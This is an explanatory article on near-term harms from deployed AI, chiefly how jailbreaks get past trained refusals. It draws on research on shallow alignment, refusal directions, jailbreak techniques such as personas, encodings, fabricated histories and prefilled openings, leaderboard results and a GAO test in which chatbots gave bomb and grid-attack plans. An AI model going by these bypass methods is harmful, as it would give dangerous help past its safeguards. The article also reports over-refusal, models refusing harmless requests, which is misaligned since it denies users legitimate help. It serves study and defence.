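# Near-term harms from deployed AI systems: jailbreaks, synthetic media and bias

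## What counts as a near-term harm

Near-term harms are those that AI systems now in use cause or help to cause, as opposed to harms that people expect from future systems. They range from a wrongful arrest after a false face match to a ransom call to a parent in a cloned voice. Three kinds have large research literatures. First, users write inputs called jailbreaks to get past a chatbot's safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Second, people use synthetic media (images, audio, video or text that AI has made or altered) to abuse and deceive others, often through deepfakes, which imitate a real person. Third, models show bias, meaning systematic and unjustified differences in how they treat, serve or portray groups of people.

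Near-term harms are not fully separate from catastrophic risk, though writers on AI often contrast the two. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass death or to a lasting loss of human control over events.

### Four distinctions in one phrase

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed published definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" AI issues and found that they mix four separate questions: how capable the system is (an existing one or a much more advanced one), when its effects arrive, how certain and well understood those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each question has a range of answers, and authors switch between questions, sometimes within a single definition. For example, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability,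 as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced.

The four answers can classify the same harm differently. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. If so, a present-day system would have effects lasting generations. Jailbreaks are also hard to classify. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by over 100 experts, notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025. The companies' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A jailbreak that defeats those safeguards exploits a system in use today, but its worst outcome is a catastrophe.

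"Harm that systems now in use cause or help to cause" therefore defines near-term harm only by the capability of the systems involved. The harm can be quick or slow, small or enormous. The definition does require some evidence that harm is occurring, and researchers use the word "harm" differently. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) follows the convention that risk is the chance of harm, and harm is a risk that has caused damage. Other researchers count fear of AI as a harm in itself, which changes the totals a good deal.

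### How developers build a model, and where the harms enter

A chatbot starts as a language model. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict large amounts of text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, describe the result as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ). A chatbot's model builds up the probability of a whole sequence from successive predictions:

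p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. To generate text, software draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The training objective does not distinguish a fair generalisation from a slur. If the training text mostly calls doctors "he", the model gives "he" a higher probability after "the doctor said that". This is the first point at which bias enters. Image generators learn from captioned pictures and pick up the patterns in them in much the same way.

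The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further, typically on sample conversations and judgements about which of two answers is better. This teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse requests such as help with building a bomb. The model usually keeps the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and jailbreaks get around the learned refusals to reach it. Post-training can also weaken a bias or introduce a new one, depending on whose judgements the developer collects.

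Then the developer deploys the model inside a larger system. A commercial service usually adds standing instructions to every conversation. It may also check what the user types and what the model returns with classifiers, which are models that sort text into classes such as harmful and harmless. Its staff may watch accounts for signs of misuse. A jailbreak has to get through every layer that applies. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, users can run the model on their own machines without the outer layers and retrain it until it stops refusing.

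Much abuse of synthetic media requires no failure at any of these stages. A voice generator that copies a voice convincingly is working as its developer intended, and the harm enters when a user picks a victim. But a service that undresses photographs of real people on request plainly lacks a safeguard. Bias can also enter late. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, trace separate biases to data collection, model design, evaluation and deployment. Deployment bias appears when an organisation uses a model in a setting its designers did not anticipate, or lets it make decisions when they built it to advise. Many of the systems in question are not chatbots. For example, software that ranks job applicants can rank them unfairly even though it has no refusals for anyone to bypass.

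### The main taxonomies

Researchers have drawn up dozens of lists of AI harms, and three show most of the variety. Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind used workshops and a literature review to identify 21 risks from language models in six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated" and expected anticipated risks to become observed ones over time. A longer preprint of the same work, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), defines malicious uses by intent, as those in which users or product developers try to cause harm.

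*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts harms mainly by what happens to the people affected, into five types: representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and societal. Bengio and colleagues instead sort harms by cause: malicious use, malfunction, and systemic risks from wide adoption, such as changes to the labour market.

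| | Weidinger and colleagues | Shelby and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Malicious uses | No category; depends on the harm that follows | A route to malicious use |
| Synthetic media | Text only: misinformation, malicious uses | Interpersonal (sexual imagery, harassment); societal (disinformation) | Malicious use |
| Bias | Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Representational, allocative, quality-of-service | Outside the 2026 edition's narrower scope |

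Of the three, jailbreaks are the hardest to classify as a harm. A jailbreak is a means, and nobody is hurt until someone uses what the model then provides, so a taxonomy that sorts by injury has no category for it.

Shelby and colleagues' scheme includes two terms that, they note, have dominated research on bias since 2017. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from a marginalised group in an area that affects material well-being, such as housing, employment, credit or health care. One example is a recruiting tool that ranks men's résumés above women's. Shelby and colleagues trace the discussion of allocative harm in machine learning to Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. A representational harm occurs when a system reinforces a group's subordinate standing, for example by stereotyping the group, demeaning it or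 leaving it out. A standard example is Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that advertisements with the word "arrest" appeared more often beside searches for Black-identifying first names.

Allocative and representational harms require different evidence. Allocative harms involve decisions that an auditor can compare across groups. Representational harms may not leave such definite evidence, and Weidinger and colleagues point out that some stereotyping is detectable only over multiple samples. A single picture of a male chief executive is unremarkable, but a hundred in a row suggest a stereotype. Quality-of-service harm, where a system works worse for some people, can become allocative. A speech recogniser that mistranscribes certain accents is a nuisance on a telephone, but in software that scores recorded job interviews, the same fault can keep an applicant from getting the job.

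### Counting incidents

The two main public records of these harms are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions, mostly press reports, and its editors group the reports of each harm or near harm under one numbered incident. The numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, though this only roughly matches the count of incidents. The Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses software to identify and classify events in the news automatically. It listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026.

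The second figure is more than ten times the first largely because the two counts follow different rules. The monitor includes "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm, and its classifier applies that label broadly. Entries from 2 December 2026 include two events that injured no one: Elon Musk warning in interviews that AI might end humanity, and the Greek prime minister talking to students about deepfakes.

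Both totals are rising. An earlier copy of the OECD page, whose newest entry dated from mid-September 2026, listed about 17,048 entries, so the monitor added some 2,500 in eleven weeks. Atherton (2026) counted 148 new incident IDs in the other database from May to July 2026 in *AI Incident Roundup*, up from 108 over the three months to January in the February 2026 roundup. That 37% increase does not mean that AI became 37% more harmful in half a year.

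Write N for the number of recorded incidents in a period, U for the number of times people use AI systems, h for the share of uses that do harm, and r for the share of harms that somebody reports and the database takes in. Then

N = U × h × r

and the databases supply only N. Suppose use grew by half between the two periods while reporting held steady: harm per use would have fallen by about 9%. Suppose instead that use stayed flat and the editors worked through a backlog: the rise would reflect nothing except their diligence. Without U and r, no arithmetic recovers h.

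The share of incidents that get reported varies widely. Atherton warns readers not to take clusters in the database as measures of frequency, and gives Kosovo as an example. Reports of AI-generated media around an election there prompted a search back through the local press. Of the 25 incidents in that quarter's group on political influence, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The OECD publishes incidents as a share of all AI events in the news, and that share has fallen. But because the ratio is based on news events rather than the number of times people use AI, it tracks what journalists write about and is little evidence of what happens to users.

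Some harms are also reported more than others. Rao and colleagues used a language model to classify 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database and compared them with the risks that developers list when they publish models. Malicious use made up 22% of incidents and 4% of developers' stated risks, while discrimination and toxic content made up 27% of incidents and 44% of stated risks. The gap suggests that developers overlook deliberate misuse, but it also partly reflects news coverage, since slow and diffuse harms are harder to trace and reporters cover them less. For example, a lender's slightly skewed credit model may never make the news, while a faked video of a politician is reported the same day.

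Severity is just as hard to judge from incident records. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pilot was small, but the result is a reason to distrust any chart of "severe incidents" over time. Bengio and colleagues conclude that harms from scams, blackmail and sexual imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how serious they are remain limited.

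### What users themselves report

Researchers can also identify harms from people's complaints instead of news reports. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to filter 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 down to 575,000 about AI harms. They then had the model build a taxonomy from the posts, without showing it any expert list. It produced 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

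Reddit users' picture of AI harms differs sharply from that of experts. User frustration is the largest category, at 45% of posts, followed by errors and fabrications at 16% and psychological distress at 14%. Half of the distress posts concern anxiety about AI itself. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24 subdomains in an expert taxonomy from MIT, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the centralisation of power. Users also described harms absent from the taxonomy, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion, which came up in about 8,500 posts.

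The bias category holds 12% of posts, but most of these are gig workers' complaints about pay and scheduling algorithms or complaints about recommendation systems. Demographic disparity and automated hiring, the two subcategories closest to bias in the sense of unequal treatment of groups, together hold fewer than 11,000 posts, about 2% of the total. Deepfakes and other synthetic media abuse account for 2.6%. The subcategory that covers both jailbreaks and attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads accounts for 0.6%.

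These percentages aren't rates of harm either. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and when the researchers checked 50 posts that the filter had flagged as harms, 15 were not. The posts also depend on who is in a position to complain, and over 70% describe harm to the person writing. An applicant screened out by a biased model seldom learns why, so they can't easily post about it. Harms from jailbreaks are even less likely to show up, because the person who writes a jailbreak gets what they wanted from the model, and anyone harmed as a result may never have used the system.

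## Why a model's trained refusals can be bypassed

Jailbreaks work because post-training teaches a model to refuse without removing what it learned in pretraining.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests with example replies, which are refusals when the request is harmful, and adjust the model's parameters to make those replies more probable. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own replies, people or another model score them, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones.

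Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer, and developers train that reasoning too. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe deliberative alignment, the method behind OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. OpenAI gave a model the written safety policy along with a request, recorded the reasoning and the answer, and then trained on both with the policy taken out of the prompt. The trained model produces similar reasoning without having the rules in front of it. For GPT-5, OpenAI stopped rewarding a correct choice between complying and refusing. It scored each reply for helpfulness h and safety s, both between 0 and 1, and set the reward to

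r = h × s

A detailed answer that badly breaks the policy has a safety score of s = 0 and receives no reward. A bare refusal is safe but receives little reward, while a refusal that offers safe alternatives can receive a substantial reward.

None of these methods deletes the underlying knowledge. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, retrained an open-weight chat model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. After six parameter updates, its rate of harmful replies on a benchmark covering eleven kinds of misuse rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. A hundred examples can't teach a model much about eleven kinds of misuse, so it must already have had the knowledge.

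*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares refusal training with "unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular training data. After a few steps of further training on similarly structured sentences, the models trained to refuse recovered nearly all the suppressed information, while the unlearned models recovered less. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) shows that unlearning also leaves traces. Some small models trained on chess learned to get out of check and then had the skill removed. Models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much training text to acquire it as these models needed to regain it. After one common removal method, most of the skill came back within 12 training steps on data with no examples of it.

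Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining can keep a model from learning it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about weapons of mass destruction before training and cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* argues that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is little use to a bomber even if it never refuses. A model that has the knowledge but is trained to refuse can still help the bomber once jailbroken, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the most capable models then keep nearly all their ability.

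### What counts as a jailbreak

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) use "jailbreak" narrowly to mean rewording a forbidden request in the ordinary chat interface, without changing the model's parameters.

The modifications are of a few broad types. Some present the request as part of a story, a persona or a job that seems to justify it. Others disguise the request by putting it into a code or an uncommon language, or by breaking up the words. An attacker can also invent a conversation history in which the model appears to have complied in earlier turns, which makes complying again a likely continuation, or start with harmless questions and escalate in small steps. Attackers also run automated searches for wording that works, and some of the results look like gibberish to people.

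Retraining a model until it stops refusing, as Qi and colleagues did, is therefore not a jailbreak in this sense. It can be done to open-weight models and to models that companies let their customers fine-tune. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. In the same experiments, fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%.

Unlike a jailbreak, prompt injection usually targets the model's user. The attacker is typically a third party who hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read while working for the user. The user may have asked only for a summary of the day's mail. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one sequence of tokens, with no reliable barrier between them, so it may act on the hidden text. Training a model to refuse dangerous topics does little to prevent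 this, because the action can look harmless, such as forwarding a file. Some researchers use the terms loosely. Zhu and colleagues, for example, list "prompt injections" among their jailbreaks.

Models also answer some harmful requests without being tricked. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two questions that asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model refused the more bluntly worded question and answered the neutral one in full, because its training had tied refusal to the apparent intent of the request. A fireworks technician might well ask the neutral question, which makes it hard to draw the line by intent.

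### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed the two explanations that most later work starts from. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. One of their jailbreaks imposed style rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 followed the rules, and once it had begun an answer, its pretraining made it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. When the researchers inverted the rules, the model gave no forbidden answers to any prompt in the set.

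The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training, so a model learns abilities that safety training doesn't cover. For instance, large models learn to read some text encodings from web data. If safety training contains no encoded requests, the model may decode a harmful one and answer it rather than refuse.

The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful prompts drawn from the developers' own safety testing, and tried the strongest attacks on another 317. Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts. This is good evidence that the principles are useful for finding weaknesses, but weaker evidence about what causes them, because the researchers could not inspect the training data and the two categories are broad enough to fit almost any jailbreak after the fact. Two years later,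 *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood".

More direct evidence of a competition has since come from inside the models. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) reports experiments that switched off individual attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, and measured the effect on jailbreak success. Judged by that effect, some heads support safety and others support continuing the text.

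OpenAI's newer reward partly addresses the conflict by giving no credit for helpfulness when a reply is clearly unsafe. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of training. The new version was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the old one on openly malicious requests. But a better reward shapes only the replies that come up in training, so it does not by itself fix mismatched generalisation.

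Training a model to reason about the rules also leaves gaps. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models to imitate the safety reasoning of stronger ones. When the small models gave unsafe replies, their internal states were closer to those of the original models, before this training. Their replies also varied between attempts. A sizeable share of the prompts that had produced an unsafe reply produced safe ones in more than half of eight attempts. A refusal is therefore probable rather than certain, and a user who tries again may get a different result. The largest model trained had 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in leading commercial systems.

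### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi and colleagues offered a more mechanical account. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful reply made up of tokens h₁, h₂ and so on. Then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful reply close to zero by lowering only the probability that the model begins one. A model trained this way would still readily continue a harmful reply that had already begun. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

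The researchers tested the idea on two families of open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma. The chat versions began about 96% of their replies to 330 harmful instructions with one of a few stock refusal phrases. The researchers then supplied the opening words of a refusal to the versions without safety training. The most effective phrase cut harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, reproducing most of the effect of safety training. When they instead started the chat models' replies with the beginning of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over half. They also compared next-token probabilities along harmful replies in the models with and without safety training, and found the largest differences at the first few tokens.

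Ordinary training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example replies do not begin with dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never trained to recover from one.

The account explains why many jailbreaks aim only at getting an agreeable first sentence, and why sampling many replies sometimes turns up a harmful one. Qi and colleagues tried a remedy it suggests, fine-tuning the Llama chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful reply breaks off and becomes a refusal. When replies began with a harmful opening of 40 tokens, the rate of harmful completions dropped from 57.0% to 4.5%, with little loss of general usefulness. The success rate of jailbreaks found by automated search fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark. The remaining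 19% suggests that shallowness is only part of the problem.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety alignment as shallow and tries to exploit this by training the model to write a short assessment first and let the resulting decision control the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) complicates this diagnosis. It inserts, partway through a harmful reply, the formatting markers that normally open the model's turn, and reports that signs of harmfulness in the model's internal state at those markers become clearer as the reply gets longer. The model keeps writing even though this information is present deep into the reply.

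### The internal representation of refusal

To process a token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which can be treated as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

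Arditi and colleagues identified a direction in the activations of each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. This helps explain why refusal is so easy to remove from an open-weight model while its other abilities survive. They also found that one kind of machine-generated jailbreak text suppresses the same direction.

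Later studies have kept the central result but found that more than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found that many pointed well away from one another. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

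A more important revision separates refusing a request from recognising that it is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identifies a second direction, for harmfulness, along which pushing activations leads a model to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing that judgement. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals during successful jailbreaks of two small models. Persona framing suppressed refusal but left the harm signal intact. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal, and disguising it as computer code suppressed both. These results fit the older theory fairly well. The persona case looks like competing objectives, with the harm recognised but outweighed, and the code case looks like mismatched generalisation.

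Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, traced where the harm signal loses its influence. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same form and measured how strongly the model's activations separated the two, setting the separation without role-play at 1. When role-play got past a refusal, the score was still 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the reply begins. When the model refused despite the role-play, the score where the reply begins was 0.26 to 0.30. Editing the activations there could restore refusals, so those activations affect whether the model refuses. The edits were not selective, though, and one raised refusals of harmless requests by 87.4 percentage points in Gemma.

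Different jailbreaks may work for different reasons. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, searched case by case for the smallest set of internal changes that would restore the refusal. In a Llama model they needed six changes on average, while earlier methods often failed after 20. Nearly all this evidence comes from open-weight models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The practical value of the harm signal is also in doubt. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) finds that reading the signal works no better than watching what the model does when both methods wrongly flag the same share of harmless requests.

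### Adversarial examples and the limits of patching

Machine-learning researchers met a version of this problem a decade before chatbots. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that image classifiers which performed well on ordinary photographs would mislabel them after changes too small for a person to notice. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues soon gave a simple explanation. Suppose a classifier scores an image by multiplying each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adding up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by

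ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes that are each too small to see can together alter the label a classifier assigns. This argument assumes a linear classifier, but real classifiers are close enough to linear for it to hold.

Wei and colleagues point out that jailbreaks differ from adversarial images. An adversarial image makes a classifier err, while a jailbreak draws out something the model can do well. People can also usually read a jailbreak, and the same one may work for many requests. In both cases, the defender trains on a finite set of examples, and the attacker can search for inputs outside that set.

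The history of defending image classifiers is discouraging. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading conference. Seven worked mainly by obscuring the information that existing attacks used to find changes that would fool the classifier. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Training on images altered to fool the classifier gives more durable protection, but mainly against the kinds of change included in the training, and it often makes the classifier somewhat less accurate on normal images.

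A developer patches a chatbot in a similar way, by adding known jailbreaks to the training data with refusals as the correct replies. This stops those jailbreaks and close variants of them. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts just 50 tokens long, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of the ones that make sense. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) note in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* that defenders have to anticipate many strategies, while an attacker needs only one prompt that works. For example, in Wei and colleagues' tests, the new attacks obtained answers to all 32 prompts, which came from the developers' own safety work.

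Making the model refuse more readily across the board is not a good solution, because it also makes the model refuse harmless requests, as Joad and colleagues' experiments show. Wei and colleagues did not expect larger models to solve the problem either. Scale does not resolve conflicts between objectives, and it can widen the mismatch, since a model that learns to read more languages and formats in pretraining may never have learned to refuse in them.

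## How resistance to jailbreaks is tested

Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak gets real help from a model. A jailbreak that gets real help with 30 of 40 requests has a rate of 75%. Two careful teams can report very different rates for the same model, because the rate depends heavily on which requests they choose, how many tries they allow and how they decide that an answer is real help.

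A model's responses to direct harmful requests show little about its resistance to jailbreaks. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with and without five jailbreak methods, and the attacks changed the models' safety ranking. Meta's Llama models looked safe when asked directly, but under attack their rate of harmful replies rose several-fold, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Anthropic's Claude models remained resistant, and in some cases their rate of harmful replies fell.

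### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The most detailed public comparison of leading models comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half are openly malicious, and the other half state no intention but ask for technical details with little use except to do harm. For the second half, the team avoided questions such as how to get a gun to shoot a crowd, because without the stated purpose, this is an ordinary question about getting a gun.

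The team then collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 present the harmful request, for example as a missing passage in a fictitious technical manual. The rest add things like a persona, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) put together another 500 by hand.

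Running 1,500 jailbreaks on 360 requests against four models would take 2.16 million conversations, so the team screened them in stages. They first tested each jailbreak on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tested it on all 72 requests in the domain. The team called a jailbreak universal for a model if it worked on at least 75% of the requests (54 of 72) in at least one domain. A jailbreak that works three times in four would fail the first screen less than 3% of the time, so this screen loses few good candidates.

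FAR.AI tested four companies' flagship models in the summer of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June and the other three in the week of 13 July:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random | Among 500 expert-built | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
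| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

The four models differed much less when no jailbreak was used. The team sent each of the 360 plain requests to each model ten times and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies gave real help. Grok answered 15, Gemini and GPT one each, and Claude none.

Expertise made a large difference. The share of jailbreaks that proved universal rose from 6.3% in the random pool to 77% in the expert's pool for Grok, and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. The expert's pool was half the size of the random one and was not tailored to any particular model. Its jailbreaks mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random ones, but more successfully, as shown by the near-perfect correlation between the two pools' success rates across models and domains.

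Grok 4.5 and Gemini were weak except in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either. The systems around both models blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model generated anything, but Gemini's blocked almost none in the other four domains. The companies seem to have concentrated this blocking on the domain they thought most dangerous.

### What the dollar figures mean

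FAR.AI calculates the average cost of a universal jailbreak by dividing the money spent attacking a model by the number found. It found 63 for Grok 4.5 at about $58 each, which implies a total of roughly $3,700. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the average as low as $24 for Grok in the cyber domain. These averages apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

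An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found are near copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second cost estimate, for an attacker who screens candidates one at a time and stops at the first that proves universal, and corrected it for near copies. The estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the method gives only a lower bound of about $14,200.

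The launch statement's contrast between $58 and more than $14,000 mixes the two estimates. Using only the second estimate, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models is still at least 70-fold to 140-fold. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried.

### Mistakes by the grader

People can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so FAR.AI had a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, grade them. It scored each reply on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained. A reply had to pass all three tests to count as a success. Five members of the team then labelled 600 replies by hand to check the grader.

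The grader's false positive rate was 2.3%, meaning that it passed 2.3% of the replies that gave no real help. Its false negative rate was 23.6%, so it missed nearly a quarter of the replies that did. If t is the true success rate and m the measured one, then

m = t × (1 − 0.236) + (1 − t) × 0.023

and therefore

t = (m − 0.023) / (1 − 0.236 − 0.023)

A measured rate of 50% implies a true rate of t = 0.477 / 0.741, or about 64%. The measured rate is too low because the grader misses far more successes than it falsely reports. The correction is most reliable near 50% because, for Grok and Gemini, the team deliberately labelled about equal numbers of replies that the grader had passed and failed. With a different mix, the two error rates would probably change.

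The grader also missed a third of the true successes in biology, which casts some doubt on the good results there. If it missed a third of the successes for a jailbreak that always worked, that jailbreak would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly across jailbreaks, since ten expert-built ones did pass in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of resistance than finding none in cyber, where the grader missed only 11% of true successes.

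The grader's miss rate is unknown for the strongest models. The team labelled 200 randomly chosen replies from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but ended up with no true successes from which to measure it. Human labels can also be wrong. When the team blindly rechecked the 84 replies on which the grader and the first human label disagreed, it reversed 18 of the human labels.

### What a zero leaves open

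If a share p of all possible combinations would work as universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 0.003, so a search that finds nothing is still compatible with about 0.3% of combinations working. In a space of 100 million combinations, that is about 300,000 jailbreaks. Statisticians approximate this share as 3 divided by the number of draws, a shortcut called the rule of three.

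An attacker choosing combinations at random would need to try about 330, on average, to find one that works. FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 rests on this reasoning, so it partly reflects how many combinations FAR.AI tried. If the team had tried 10,000 and still found none that worked, the bound would have been about ten times higher for the same model.

The calculation also covers only combinations of these 67 building blocks. Timm and colleagues left out "dynamic" attacks, which query the target repeatedly and adjust the prompt based on its responses. Such attacks cost more but tend to work better against well-defended systems, where fixed prompts stop working. One of them, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, searches automatically for text that gets a request past a company's classifiers. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ran it against the classifiers protecting three earlier Claude models,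 and 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests got through. FAR.AI itself describes its leaderboard as "a floor" and cautions that it doesn't show that a system is safe.

### Persistent people

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, covertly tested four of the most popular services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its staff used them to plan attacks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, all four produced feasible plans, each in less than 12 hours. Two gave information for building and detonating a bomb meant to cause mass casualties. The other two gave plans for attacking the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms.

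In every case the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but GAO's staff got around them with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. None of the information was new, but the services assembled it in hours, and GAO estimates that the work would otherwise take weeks or months.

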